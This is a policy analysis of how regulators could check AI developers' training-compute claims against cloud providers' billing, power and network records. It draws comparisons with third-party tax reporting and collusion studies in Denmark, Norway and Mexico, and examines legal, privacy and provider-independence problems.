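In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald describe a compute accounting procedure they call a compute provisioning audit. The provider groups its allocation logs and billing records by customer identifier and calculates the FLOP for each job. It then adds up each customer's jobs and checks the total against the chip-hours it billed. If the provider can't measure utilization, it assumes a default value or infers the FLOP from power use. To limit the intrusion, the audits could be confined to high-risk places and to customers who use more than a set number of chip-hours per quarter.

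The resulting twice-yearly reports come closer to an information return than the two earlier proposals do, but they are meant to enforce a cap on rentals. A regulator can enforce a cap knowing only the customer's total, but to enforce a disclosure law it needs to know how much of that total went into a particular model.

Avellar and Grunewald rate the audits as moderately effective, meaning that they give meaningful assurance but a sophisticated actor could evade them. The rating is their judgment, since export control agencies do not yet use such audits and nobody has tested them. They also concede that most of their methods depend on records that the companies supply and could falsify.

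### What a provider can see

The table lists the main kinds of information about a customer, starting with what the provider can most easily obtain.

| Information | What it reveals | Does the provider have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, login locations | Who is renting, unless the details are false | Yes |
| Type and number of chips, hours rented | The most computing the customer could have done | Yes, for billing |
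| Power use, traffic between servers | Roughly how hard the chips worked, and which ones worked together | Usually |
| Activity inside each chip | Utilization, and so a closer estimate of FLOP | Sometimes |
| Code, training data, settings | Which model the customer trained, and how | Normally no |

Billing records are the most dependable. A customer can give a false address, but Heim and colleagues consider it very difficult or impossible for a customer to alter the record of which chips it used and for how long. Orders are also informative, because a customer who asks for tens of thousands of chips joined by a very fast network is more likely than others to be planning a large training run.

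Power readings add some information about how hard the chips worked. A busy server draws far more power than an idle one, but power does not rise in proportion to the number of operations, so a provider would have to calibrate the relationship for each type of chip. Network traffic shows which servers are working on the same job. During a large training run, servers exchange data with one another in regular patterns and communicate little with the internet, whereas servers running a model for the public receive requests and send answers over the internet.

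Chips also contain counters that record the chips' activity. Ansari notes that Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can already count operations and memory accesses. But Nvidia designed these counters to help engineers find faults, and Ansari considers them a weak defense against a customer who wants to deceive. Some customers rent "bare metal" servers, on which they control all the software. The provider can see less of what happens inside these servers, though it still runs the network.

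Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024 and found that providers often already collect data on power, networks and servers to improve their service. A reporting duty might therefore require little new equipment, at least for large providers.

The major providers promise not to look at customers' code or data without permission or a legal order. Some also sell "confidential computing", in which the hardware hides a customer's data from the provider even while the chips are processing it. The same technology might eventually let a customer prove one fact about a training run, such as the amount of compute it used, without revealing anything else. Heim and colleagues reported that nobody had yet fully tested this in commercial use.

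### Telling training from other work

Developers rent chips both for training new models and for inference, which means running finished models for their users. If a developer says that half of its chip-hours went to inference, a provider might be able to check this from the pattern of activity, without seeing the code.

In older tests, software classified AI jobs correctly about 95 percent of the time. Heim and colleagues doubted that it would be as accurate in commercial data centers, because the researchers had mostly run the test jobs themselves, with standard software on a few kinds of hardware. Even a 5 percent error rate could be too high if each error led a provider to report an innocent customer.

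Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) report stronger results in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*. They attached a probe to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings covering 17 language models and 25 other kinds of computing. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models it had not encountered. Because the probe is outside the chip, a customer can't alter its measurements by falsifying the chip's own readings.

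Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for signs of training in the power use of a whole data center rather than a single chip. In a large training run, thousands of chips repeat the same cycle of calculations together, which gives their power use a rhythm. Their method tracks this rhythm as it speeds up and slows down. In tests on simulated power data, it detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs and wrongly flagged inference 1 percent of the time. It needed only a meter that takes two readings per second.

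*WAVE*, a system described in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), identifies inference with 87 to 93 percent accuracy. It is impractical, however, because no paying customer would accept its overhead of 1,200 to 5,300 percent.

Accuracy in one laboratory may also not carry over to another. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tested a second detector by Gargiulo and Kulp on new recordings. The detector mislabeled as training every sample of "prefill", the stage of inference in which a model reads the user's prompt. The new recordings differed from those used to develop the detector, so the test does not show how it would perform after adjustment. But a provider that installed it unchanged could have accused an honest customer.

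The same paper proposes a method better suited to matching. It needs recordings only of the work the customer has declared, and it checks whether the chip's electrical current fits them. The provider would be confirming that the customer is doing what it said, which is easier than working out what an unknown customer is doing.

False alarms matter because few customers train very large models. If a provider screened 200 big customers that were not training such models, a 1 percent false-alarm rate would flag two of them on average, and a 5 percent rate would flag ten, perhaps more than the number of frontier developers it serves. In April 2026 Ansari knew of no published false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use. Kimpson and colleagues have since reported one for simulated data, but a regulator would want figures from working data centers before it penalized anyone. Customers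 could also try to disguise training as other work, although the 2026 studies suggest that many disguises would fail or waste a lot of computing.

Even a perfect classifier would leave a large gap, because the many experiments a developer usually carries out before the main training run are also training. A provider could partly separate the experiments from the main run by size, since its network data show whether 20,000 chips worked on one job for a month or on 20 smaller jobs. But it could not tell whether the developer kept or discarded the resulting model.

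### The most a customer could have computed

Compute accounting uses the earlier formula for training compute, with the number of chips and the time written separately:

FLOP = peak speed of one chip × utilization × seconds × number of chips

Heim and colleagues call the formula's result theoretical if the provider assumes a value for utilization, and empirical if the provider measures what the chips did. With utilization set at 100 percent, the formula gives the maximum number of operations the chips could have performed.

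Take a developer that rents 20,000 H100s for 60 days. Each chip can perform up to 989 trillion operations per second.

20,000 chips × 60 days × 24 hours = 28.8 million chip-hours

28.8 million chip-hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 trillion = 1.03 × 10^26 FLOP

The ceiling is just above 10^26, the threshold in California's law. But to reach 10^26, the developer would have needed to run every chip at 97.5 percent of its peak speed for all 60 days. Heim and colleagues assume 34 percent in their own example. At 40 percent utilization, the chips would have performed 4.1 × 10^25 operations, less than half the threshold. The bill for these chips therefore strongly supports a developer's claim that it stayed below 10^26 on them.

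The ceiling also lets a provider rule out nearly all of its customers without measuring anything. At 989 trillion operations per second, 10^26 operations take at least 28.1 million H100-hours. A customer that rented fewer could not have crossed that threshold with this provider, however efficient its software was.

A chip's peak speed depends on how precisely it stores each number. The figure of 989 trillion is for 16-bit numbers, and an H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers. In this example, a ceiling that also covered 8-bit training would be about 2.05 × 10^26. A reporting rule would therefore have to specify the number format or use the higher speed, which would make the ceiling looser.

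### What only the developer knows

The same bill is much weaker evidence of whether a model crossed the EU's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations. Egan and Heim estimate that developing a model can take two to four times as much computing as its training, because developers refine their models through repeated attempts. The table applies their estimate to the 28.8 million chip-hours.

| Assumption | Compute in the main training run |
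|---|---|
| Every chip at peak speed, all hours in one run | 1.03 × 10^26 |
| 40% utilization, all hours in one run | 4.1 × 10^25 |
| 40% utilization, half the hours in one run | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| 40% utilization, a quarter of the hours in one run | 1.0 × 10^25 |

The highest figure is ten times the lowest, yet all four are consistent with the same bill. A developer that wanted to report less than 10^25 would only have to attribute slightly more than three quarters of the chip-hours to experiments. The provider can confirm the total chip-hours, but the developer reports their utilization and purpose. Ecuadorian companies were in a similar position when the tax authority could confirm their revenue but not their costs. They reported more revenue, but offset nearly all of the increase by also reporting higher costs.

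The comparison with Ecuador is limited because a company can always invent another administrative expense, whereas a developer can't attribute more chip-hours to experiments than it rented. If the developer says that three quarters of its chip-hours went to small experiments, but the provider's network data show 20,000 chips working together on one job for 50 of the 60 days, the claim is false. Less of the developer's report is therefore unverified when the provider reports the size and length of each job as well as the total chip-hours.

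Utilization is also easier to check than a vague expense if the provider measures it. A default value could encourage underreporting. Suppose the regulator assumes 30 percent utilization, which gives 3.1 × 10^25 for this rental, but the developer achieved 45 percent, or 4.6 × 10^25. The developer could agree with the regulator's lower figure, as some American businesses seem to have treated the total on their card-payment form as the least they could safely declare. A regulator could avoid this by asking for the developer's figure before revealing its own estimate, or by telling the developer only the number of chip-hours.

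Even an honest developer may not know what to include when reporting training compute. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, list activities that a narrow definition would leave out, such as preparing data with other models, training versions that the developer later discards, and training a "teacher" model whose outputs improve the final one. They cite DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million, excluding the cost of its more powerful teacher model.

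The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has recommended leaving discarded versions and repeated calculations out of the count of training compute. Casper and colleagues object that developers could then move much of their work into the exempt categories. They propose counting all the compute that a developer uses on a project. This would also make it easier to match the developer's report with the provider's, because the developer would subtract less from the total that the provider observes.

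Casper and colleagues would still let developers exclude activities whose only purpose is to reduce risks to society, such as testing whether a model could help someone threaten national security, to avoid discouraging safety work. Developers would have to justify each exclusion in an itemized report that others could audit. These exclusions resemble tax deductions, and a compute provider can't confirm them. The rule also wouldn't settle how to divide basic research that contributes to several models.

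### When one customer uses two providers

Now suppose that a developer rents 12,000 H100s from each of two providers for 60 days.

| | Chip-hours | Ceiling | At 40% utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider A | 17.28 million | 6.2 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| Provider B | 17.28 million | 6.2 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| Together | 34.56 million | 1.23 × 10^26 | 4.9 × 10^25 |

Each provider would correctly conclude from its own records that the customer could not have performed 10^26 operations on its chips, but the combined ceiling exceeds that threshold. The regulator can add the two reports together only if both identify the customer in the same way.

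Egan and Heim suggest recording each customer's tax number or its equivalent. Because subsidiaries have their own numbers, providers would also have to report the parent company, which they could check against company registers. When a customer resells access to the chips, the provider would also need to identify the company that used them, since otherwise the report would list only the reseller.

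When American banks had to report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, some customers began dividing their money into smaller amounts to stay below the threshold, a practice known as structuring. Congress made structuring a crime. A compute law could likewise forbid developers to divide a training run to avoid a report, but a regulator that couldn't combine the reports would rarely detect violations.

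Heim and colleagues argue that structuring would be difficult for the models that matter most. Each new generation has needed roughly ten times as much compute as the one before. If the threshold is slightly above the current generation, a developer would have to divide the next generation's training among more than ten providers to stay below it at each. Few providers have that much capacity, and training across so many sites would be slow and hard to organize. The argument is persuasive for a run far above the threshold, but a developer could still divide a run slightly above it between two providers.

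A developer might also train part of a model with one provider and then continue with another, so Heim and colleagues want providers to record how fast a customer can compute as well as how much computing it uses in total. A customer that rents enough chips to cross the threshold within a few months deserves attention even if it leaves after a few weeks.

Adding the reports together does not prove that there was only one training run. The developer may have trained one model with each provider, or used one set of chips for inference. Records of data transfers between the two data centers would help distinguish these cases, and providers already measure traffic in and out because they sometimes charge for it.

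Avellar and Grunewald favor combining the reports on a platform where providers share information, similar to one that banks use against fraud. Egan and Heim caution that US antitrust law may restrict what competitors tell each other about their customers. A cryptographic technique called private set intersection could help, since it lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest. But if every provider reports to one regulator using the same identifier for each customer, the regulator can add up the figures itself, as the IRS does with W-2s, and the providers don't need to exchange anything.

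### A procedure for matching

None of the three proposals describes a complete system for matching providers' reports against developers' statements, but together they supply most of the steps:

1. Before the rental, the provider verifies who the customer is and who owns it, records the shared identifier and asks what the chips are for.
2. During the rental, the provider keeps a running total and notifies the regulator when the customer's ceiling passes half the threshold. In the example with two providers, both would send a notice before the end of the rental.
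3. After each quarter, the provider reports the type of chip, the chip-hours, the size and dates of the largest jobs and, if it has measured it, the utilization. The developer receives confirmation of the chip-hours that the provider has reported.
4. The developer accounts for the same chip-hours, dividing them among the main training run, experiments, inference and idle time. It also lists any chips of its own.
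5. The regulator adds up the providers' reports for each developer and compares them with the developer's account.

The regulator should compare chip-hours first. The provider and the customer can both take them from the same invoices, so the totals ought to agree almost exactly. The regulator should allow a margin for differences in how utilization is measured, and the widest margin for statements about purpose, because the provider's evidence about purpose is the least certain.

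| Mismatch | Possible innocent explanation | What the regulator could do |
|---|---|---|
| A provider reports a large customer that has filed nothing | The customer was not training a model | Ask for a statement |
| The chip-hours differ | The customer resold some of its time | Compare invoices and contracts |
| The developer reports much lower utilization than the provider measured | The developer left out repeated calculations | Examine the training logs |
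| The developer reports inference, but the activity looks like training | The classifier made a mistake | Ask for records of users' requests, then inspect if necessary |

If the developer's explanation is unconvincing, the regulator should audit all of the developer's computing, including work on its own chips. The Danish calculation showed that people have little reason to report accurately if the authority corrects only the mismatched item. A deadline and a penalty for not responding would also be necessary, since most of the Ecuadorian companies that received notices ignored them.

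Egan and Heim want the government to be able to order a provider to pause a customer's access. Heim and colleagues add milder options, such as reducing the number of chips until the developer answers, and recommend a process for appeals. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, leaving 20,000 chips idle would cost $960,000 a day. That expense gives developers a strong incentive to reply, but it also makes a pause too severe a response to a doubtful classifier result.

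Providers, too, would need a reason to comply. American banks had to report large cash transactions from 1972, but regulators did not enforce the rule for more than a decade and many banks failed to report. Reports from banks increased sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. Egan and Heim conclude that a compute regulator should show early that it is willing to impose substantial penalties.

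### Privacy and constitutional objections

Providers sell privacy as part of their service, and customers may fear that a duty to report chip-hours will grow into a duty to inspect models. Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, finds that the US Constitution probably allows the government to require reports of basic usage, but might not allow it to access a customer's encrypted data.

The Fourth Amendment protects people from unreasonable searches by the government, but under the third-party doctrine it generally does not protect information that someone has voluntarily given to a company. In 1979 the Supreme Court held that the numbers a person dials are not protected, because the telephone company records them for its own business. Lu reasons that records of how much computing a customer bought and used are similar.

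Lu expects courts to treat the contents of a customer's files differently. In 2018 the Supreme Court declined to treat a phone's location records as truly volunteered by its owner, partly because people can hardly live without a phone. Lu argues that the same concern extends to the vast amounts of sensitive data that companies keep with cloud providers, especially if they have encrypted it. However, the legal scholar Orin Kerr has argued that encryption alone does not create a constitutional right to privacy. Courts have not settled the question for data in the cloud, so both views are predictions.

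Another difficulty is that a private company can become an agent of the government if the law makes it search its customers. The closest precedents concern images of child abuse. One federal appeals court held that Google was not a government agent when it scanned files for such images, because the law required it to report what it found but did not require it to look. By this reasoning, requiring compute providers to pass on billing records would probably not make them government agents. Requiring them to run a classifier they would not otherwise use is more likely to, though a provider that already analyzes power and network data for its own purposes could cite that as evidence that it is not acting for the government.

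The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak. Courts are more lenient when the required statement is commercial, purely factual and uncontroversial, and not too burdensome. Lu thinks a report of when a training run happened and how much computing it used would probably qualify. She is more doubtful about requiring a provider to judge whether a model could be used for harm, as the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal might have done. She also argues that making a provider write software to decrypt its customers' data would probably be unconstitutional.

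These distinctions make matching harder, because the report with the firmest legal basis is a count of chip-hours, and the regulator would still rely on the developer to report utilization and purpose. The provider's opinion that a customer was training a model would be more useful to the regulator, but it is less clearly a plain fact. A rule could reduce the legal risk by asking for measurements, such as average power use or the number of chips in each job, and leaving the regulator to interpret them.

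Supporters also reply that these reports would concern very few customers, nearly all of them large companies. European data protection law mainly protects individuals and puts fewer limits on information about companies. The small number of customers should also limit the cost. Financial institutions in the United States spent an estimated $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022, but they have to check millions of customers. Egan and Heim expected their scheme to affect a small number of customers at a small number of providers.

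Reports on foreign customers would be harder to defend. The European Union's highest court has twice struck down agreements on transferring personal data to the United States because they did not protect Europeans' privacy well enough. Heim and colleagues suggest that a US provider could report a customer in an allied country to that country's government, which would share some of the information with the US government. The two governments would need a common form and identifier to match reports.

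Heim and colleagues also describe a less intrusive system, in which providers tell the government about a customer only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. Most records would stay private. But developers would no longer expect the regulator to have a provider's figure to compare with theirs for every large training run, and providers would have to decide whether to report their best customers.

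## Employers and workers who agree on a false wage

Matching exposes a false tax return only if the third party has reported accurately. If a café owner reports half of a waiter's pay and hands over the rest in cash, the waiter can declare the same low figure and the two records will agree. The evasion model behind the Danish audit experiment assumes that employers and workers do not collude in this way. Researchers in Norway and Mexico have found signs that employers, especially small firms, report less than they pay.

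### What the two sides save

Norwegian tax rates for 2014, listed in *Collusive Tax Evasion by Employers and Employees* (Bjørneby, Alstadsæter and Telle, 2018), show why employers and workers may both want to underreport wages. On an extra 100 kroner of wages, a worker owed 27 kroner in income tax and 8.2 in social security contributions, and the employer owed another 14.1 in contributions. The employer therefore spent 114.1 kroner, of which the worker kept 64.8.

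An employer that hides a wage cannot deduct it from its taxable profit. This gives the employer a reason to report wages in full, even if the worker would prefer a low figure. The table shows what happens to the 114.1 kroner in each case, with profit tax at the Norwegian rate of 27 percent.

| | Tax and contributions | Left for employer and worker |
|---|---|---|
| Wage declared | 49.3 | 64.8 |
| Wage hidden, sales declared | 30.8 | 83.3 |
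| Wage and sales both hidden | 0 | 114.1 |

Even after the café pays the extra profit tax, the two sides together are 18.5 kroner better off and can share the gain. If the café also hides the cash sales that paid for the wage, it has no extra profit to declare, so the two sides save the full 49.3 kroner, plus any value-added tax on the sales.

Kleven, Kreiner and Saez, three of the researchers from the Danish experiment, argue in *Why Can Modern Governments Tax So Much?* (2015) that the deduction is enough to keep an employer honest if the government taxes wages and profits at the same rate and can see the firm's sales and purchases. The firm then saves nothing by hiding wages, because any amount missing from wages turns up as profit. But Norway taxed wages more heavily than profits, and a business that takes cash can often hide some of its sales.

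Norway, like Denmark, sends people a tax return already filled in with their employer's figures, so a worker can go along with an understated wage by not correcting it. Bjørneby and colleagues point out that an unskilled worker, or one without the right to work, may have no alternative to undeclared pay except leaving the country.

### Why the agreement breaks down in a large firm

In the model of Kleven, Kreiner and Saez, a firm declares no wages if everyone in it is certain to keep quiet, because hiding them then saves tax at no risk. In practice, someone may reveal the true wages. A worker who has quarreled with the boss may inform on the firm, a new recruit may disapprove of the arrangement, or someone may show an inspector the true accounts by mistake.

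Let q be the chance that any one worker reveals the truth, N the number of workers who know it, and θ, as before, the penalty as a fraction of the evaded tax. If each worker's decision is independent of the others', the chance that all of them keep quiet is (1 − q)^N, so

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − q)^N

The model assumes that the authority learns nothing unless somebody talks, and that the firm's records then prove the whole scheme. For a firm and its workers who hide an amount T in tax,

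expected gain = T − [1 − (1 − q)^N](1 + θ)T

This is the Danish formula, except that the chance of detection depends on how many people know about the evasion instead of how much income is hidden. Evasion is profitable only when (1 − q)^N is greater than θ/(1 + θ).

For example, suppose that each worker has a 1 percent chance of revealing the truth and that the penalty equals the evaded tax.

| Workers who know | Chance of detection | Expected gain per 100 of hidden tax |
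|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 90 |
| 20 | 18% | 64 |
| 69 | 50% | 0 |
| 200 | 87% | −73 |

In the model, a firm with fewer than 69 workers gains on average by hiding all its wages, while a larger firm does best by declaring them all. This can explain why large firms report accurately even where audits are rare and fines are low.

The exact cutoff means little, because the 1 percent figure is only an assumption. If each worker had a 0.1 percent chance of talking, the cutoff would be 693 workers. With the chance still at 1 percent but a penalty of 30 percent of the evaded tax, Norway's ordinary rate in 2014, it would be 146. The assumption that workers decide independently whether to talk may also be too optimistic. If they all belong to one family, or all fear losing their jobs, each additional worker adds less risk of exposure.

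An informer needs evidence, so having many employees is not enough on its own to expose a false wage. A large firm can hardly pay its staff, plan production or borrow money without accurate accounts. It could keep a second, false set for the tax authority, but many employees would still use the true one. A small business that buys and sells in cash may have no true accounts for anyone to reveal.

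If workers know only about their own pay, a large firm can also limit how many people know about the evasion by hiding the pay of a few workers and reporting everyone else's truthfully. With the numbers in the example and equal wages, a firm of 1,000 would do best to hide the pay of 31 workers, or about 3 percent of its payroll. If wages differed, it would choose the highest-paid. Kleven, Kreiner and Saez see the same logic in illegal corporate tax shelters, which save a lot of tax and which only a few accountants understand. A large firm's report is therefore more trustworthy for an ordinary worker's wage than for a figure that few employees ever see.

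Governments can encourage workers to inform by paying them. Suppose that ten workers have each hidden the same amount. One who informs has to repay a tenth of the total tax and fines, so any reward above a tenth of that total leaves that worker better off. The IRS pays informers 15 to 30 percent of the tax it recovers in cases above $2 million, and by this reasoning even the lowest reward would break up an agreement among seven people. But an informer may lose a job and friends, and few small firms hide $2 million in tax.

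### Unannounced visits in Norway

Even when the employer's and worker's documents match, an inspector can find evasion by visiting the workplace and comparing the people there with those on the payroll. But an undeclared worker can claim to have just started. During Danish inspections in 2004, a third of unregistered workers said it was their first day.

To prevent this excuse, Norway required restaurants, hairdressers, beauticians, and car repair and car care businesses from 2014 to keep an on-site register of everyone at work, with each person's start and finish times. Bjørneby and colleagues worked with the tax administration in Oslo to test the effect of checking these registers. They divided 2,462 firms into 12 groups by industry, size and suspected risk, and randomly selected 923 firms from within the groups for unannounced visits. The other 1,539 served as a comparison.

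The fine for failing to keep a register was about €1,000, plus €200 for each person missing from it. About a third of the firms that inspectors visited had broken the rules at least once. Some may not have known about the new rule, so this does not show that a third of them evaded tax.

The better evidence is what firms later reported to the tax authority. The researchers left out the tenth of firms with the most employees and compared reports for 2012 and 2014. Firms selected for a visit reported 18 percent more in wages and 22 percent more employees than they would have if they had followed the comparison group's trend. Because the number of employees rose at least as fast as wages, many firms had probably left some workers out of their reports instead of reporting them at a low wage. A few firms may have raised pay or hired people after the visit, but the researchers doubt that this explains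 most of the increase.

The Danish audits had no effect on third-party-reported income, but they relied largely on documents, so they do not rule out the kind of collusion that seems to have existed in Oslo.

The Norwegian estimate of 18 percent is uncertain, with a margin of error that runs from almost zero to about 36 percent. When the researchers included the largest firms, the estimate fell to 9 percent and was no longer statistically significant. But inspectors visited only about half of the selected firms, partly because many had closed or moved, so 18 percent understates the effect of an actual visit. The estimate for firms that received a visit is 77 percent, but it is too imprecise to rule out chance. The published article, *Limits to third-party reporting* (2021), keeps the 18 percent figure.

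The estimated effect was largest, at 28 percent, among firms that had reported no employees in 2012. This fits the argument about firm size, but the differences between size groups could be due to chance.

The experiment measured how much more firms reported after the visits, not how much they still hid. The tax authority had also chosen these trades because it thought evasion was easy in them. The result is therefore compatible with very low evasion on wages in the economy as a whole.

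### Mexican pensions and the reported wage

Mexican workers once had little reason to care what wages their employers reported. Employers paid social security contributions of 18 to 23 percent of the reported wage, and most workers paid another 2 to 5 percent. But health care and child care did not depend on that wage, and more than 80 percent of retirees received the minimum pension. The tax deduction for wages also gave many employers little reason to report accurately, since 70 percent of corporations declared no income in the early 1990s.

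*Enlisting Employees in Improving Payroll-Tax Compliance* (Kumler, Verhoogen and Frías, 2023) compares the wages employers reported to the social security agency with the take-home pay workers reported in a household survey. The researchers could not link individuals across the two sources, so they compared groups of men of similar age in the same city, industry and size of firm. The table converts their 1990 results into the employer-reported wage as a share of the survey wage, both after tax.

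| Employees in the firm | Reported wage as a share of survey wage |
|---|---|
| 1–10 | 48% |
| 11–50 | 65% |
| 51–100 | 73% |
| 101–250 | 74% |
| More than 250 | 84% |

These figures use the median wage in each group. With the mean, the share is 60 percent in the smallest firms and 80 percent in the largest, so the effect of size looks weaker. Random errors in the survey answers would not explain why the gap shrinks so steadily as firms grow.

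The largest firms still under-reported wages by about a sixth, although in the simple model a firm with hundreds of workers who know about the evasion does not evade at all. One explanation is that Mexican workers had no reason to expose a practice that cost them almost nothing. Another is that many did not know what their employer had reported, in which case a large firm did not necessarily have many possible informers.

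A pension reform in July 1997 gave workers a stake in the wage their employers reported, because it replaced the old pensions with personal accounts that grew with the reported wage. Workers already in the system could still choose the old pension when they retired, and older workers usually expected to do better under it because they had little time left to save. Raising the reported wage from 100 to 200 pesos a day added about 811,000 pesos to the value of the future pension for a man aged 25 in 1997 under the new system, and about 205,000 for a man aged 55, who would do better with the old pension.

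Before the reform, underreporting followed similar trends for younger and older men. Afterward it gradually fell for men aged 45 and under relative to older men. By 2003 the younger group's ratio of survey pay to reported pay had dropped by about 8 percent relative to the older group's. A gradual change is plausible because workers needed time to understand the new accounts. But when the ratio is calculated from mean wages, the 2003 difference is about 5 percent and not statistically significant, and there was no clear pattern for women.

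These results compare age groups, so they do not show that underreporting fell overall. In a 2013 version of the study, the clearest change was a relative increase in underreporting for the oldest workers. Employers may have become more careful with younger workers' wages while continuing to understate those of older workers.

The reform also required the companies that managed the accounts to send workers a statement three times a year. Kumler and colleagues therefore cannot tell whether workers had colluded with their employers or had not known about the low reports. This matters for policy because workers who did not know might object as soon as they received a copy of the report, while workers who had colluded would also need something to gain from an accurate one.

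### How strong the evidence is for each condition

The link between firm size and honest reporting has the most support, because it appears in several countries. Random audits of Danish firms in 2007 found an evasion rate of 4.7 percent among firms with no employees and much lower rates among larger ones. But large firms also keep better records and usually take less cash, so none of these studies can separate the effect of many possible informers from that of good records.

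The best evidence on opposed interests comes from value-added tax. Buyers want their purchases recorded so they can deduct them, while sellers would rather leave the sales out. In an experiment in Chile that Kleven, Kreiner and Saez cite, random audit threats had much less effect on transactions that both buyers and sellers reported. This suggests that businesses were already reporting those transactions fairly accurately. The evidence for wages is weaker, and under Norwegian tax rates the employer and worker still gained from a false report.

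Some evidence suggests that wage reports are more accurate when workers have a stake in them, but it is only moderate because it comes from one reform that changed incentives and information together. The evidence on inspections has the strongest research design, because inspectors visited randomly chosen Norwegian firms, although the estimate is imprecise. A tax authority can also arrange inspections more easily than it can make firms larger or give employers and workers opposing interests.

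## Developers that own data centers or are funded by their compute provider

A compute provider's report is an independent check only if the provider is a separate company with little reason to protect the developer. Few of the largest developers have such a provider. Google, Meta and SpaceX train mostly in their own data centers. OpenAI and Anthropic rent, but many of the companies they rent from own shares in them, compete with them or depend on their business.

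### Who supplies the largest developers

The research group Epoch AI tracks who uses the world's AI chips. The capacity estimates below come from its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which expresses each developer's capacity as an equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips.

| Developer | Capacity, December 2025 | 90% range | Main suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
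| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX |

These figures include inference and experiments as well as training finished models. They exclude chips that Google, Meta and SpaceX use for other products or rent to other companies.

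The distinction between owners and renters became less clear in 2026. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), Anthropic agreed in May to rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data center with more than 220,000 chips. Google, which probably owns more AI computing capacity than any other company, agreed to rent 110,000 chips from SpaceX for $920 million a month, starting in October. Meta has signed rental deals with CoreWeave, Google and Nebius, though probably little of that capacity was running by the end of 2025.

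OpenAI and Anthropic are adding sites of their own. Under a program called Anthropic Direct, partners will find the land and power and run the buildings, and Anthropic will lease the computing equipment, with rent of $125.2 billion over five years (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). OpenAI is leasing a 10-gigawatt campus from SoftBank's SB Energy (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). The campus has about five times the power capacity of all the computers OpenAI used at the end of 2025.

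An outside company still runs or owns part of such sites, but its records may be less useful than a cloud company's. A cloud company that charges by the chip-hour has to measure chip-hours, while a landlord or equipment lessor collects the same rent whether the chips are busy or idle, so it may have no commercial reason to measure their use.

### The share of training with an outside provider

OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for 48 percent of the five developers' combined capacity at the end of 2025. Adding Epoch AI's rough estimates of what Meta and SpaceXAI rented brings the share supplied by outside providers to about 50 percent. If every estimate were wrong in the same direction, OpenAI and Anthropic's share could be as low as 30 percent or as high as 64 percent.

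The share of training compute that outside providers supplied is harder to estimate. OpenAI used about half of its 2025 capacity for research and training, and Anthropic used more than half. Epoch AI thinks DeepMind may have used the equivalent of about a million H100s for research and training, but it has no comparable figures for Meta or SpaceXAI. If Anthropic used 60 percent of its capacity for research and training, and Meta and SpaceXAI each used between half and all of theirs, outside providers would have supplied between 38 and 47 percent of the compute the five developers used for research and training. In Denmark, by contrast, third parties reported about 95 percent of all income.

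The share may have risen since then. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026, compared with a reported $6.8 billion in all of 2025, and OpenAI planned to triple its spending over the year.

These fleets are also so large that a regulator could learn little about any one model from total chip-hours. With its capacity at the end of 2025, OpenAI could have performed at most about 1.3 × 10^28 operations in 90 days, more than 130 times California's threshold. A regulator would have to rely on the provider's figures for individual jobs.

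### Developers that supply themselves

Google, Meta and SpaceX are like self-employed people, for whom no payer files a report. Danes left out about 17 percent of the income that only they reported. There is no reason to expect the same rate from these companies, because hundreds of people may know about a large training run, while a plumber may be the only person who knows about a cash job.

The comparison holds better for what outsiders can find out. Epoch AI can use chip sales to estimate Google's total stock of AI chips fairly well, at the equivalent of 4.3 to 5.9 million H100s. To estimate DeepMind's share, it has to guess how Google divides its chips among DeepMind, cloud customers, advertising and other products. It estimates that DeepMind has between a third and two thirds of the chips in operation. Meta presents the same difficulty, because its systems for choosing posts and advertisements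 also need many AI chips.

SpaceXAI has the narrowest range in the table. SpaceX has published figures for its data centers, and Epoch AI assumes that SpaceXAI used all of that capacity until SpaceX began renting some of it out in May 2026. Outside records are therefore most informative when a site has only one user.

Even then, a regulator can't reliably infer the size of a training run from the size of a site. Meta had a cluster of 100,000 H100s by the end of 2024, but the largest run it disclosed the following year used 32,000. A regulator that assumed Meta had used the whole cluster for that run would have overestimated the number of chips by a factor of about three.

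### Providers with a stake in their customer

AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) tallies signed contracts for AI computing at face value. OpenAI's contracts total $730.4 billion and Anthropic's total $671.5 billion. The table lists their largest suppliers. Anthropic's minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft come from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

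| Provider and customer | Size of contracts | Other ties |
|---|---|---|
| Google and Anthropic | At least $121.3 billion | Shareholder, competitor, customer |
| Amazon and Anthropic | At least $110.0 billion | Shareholder, lender, competitor, customer |
| Microsoft and Anthropic | At least $44.9 billion | Shareholder, competitor, customer |
| SpaceX and Anthropic | Up to $120.5 billion | Competitor |
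| Oracle and OpenAI | About $300 billion | OpenAI accounts for all of Oracle's contracts in the tally |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $250 billion | Shareholder, competitor |
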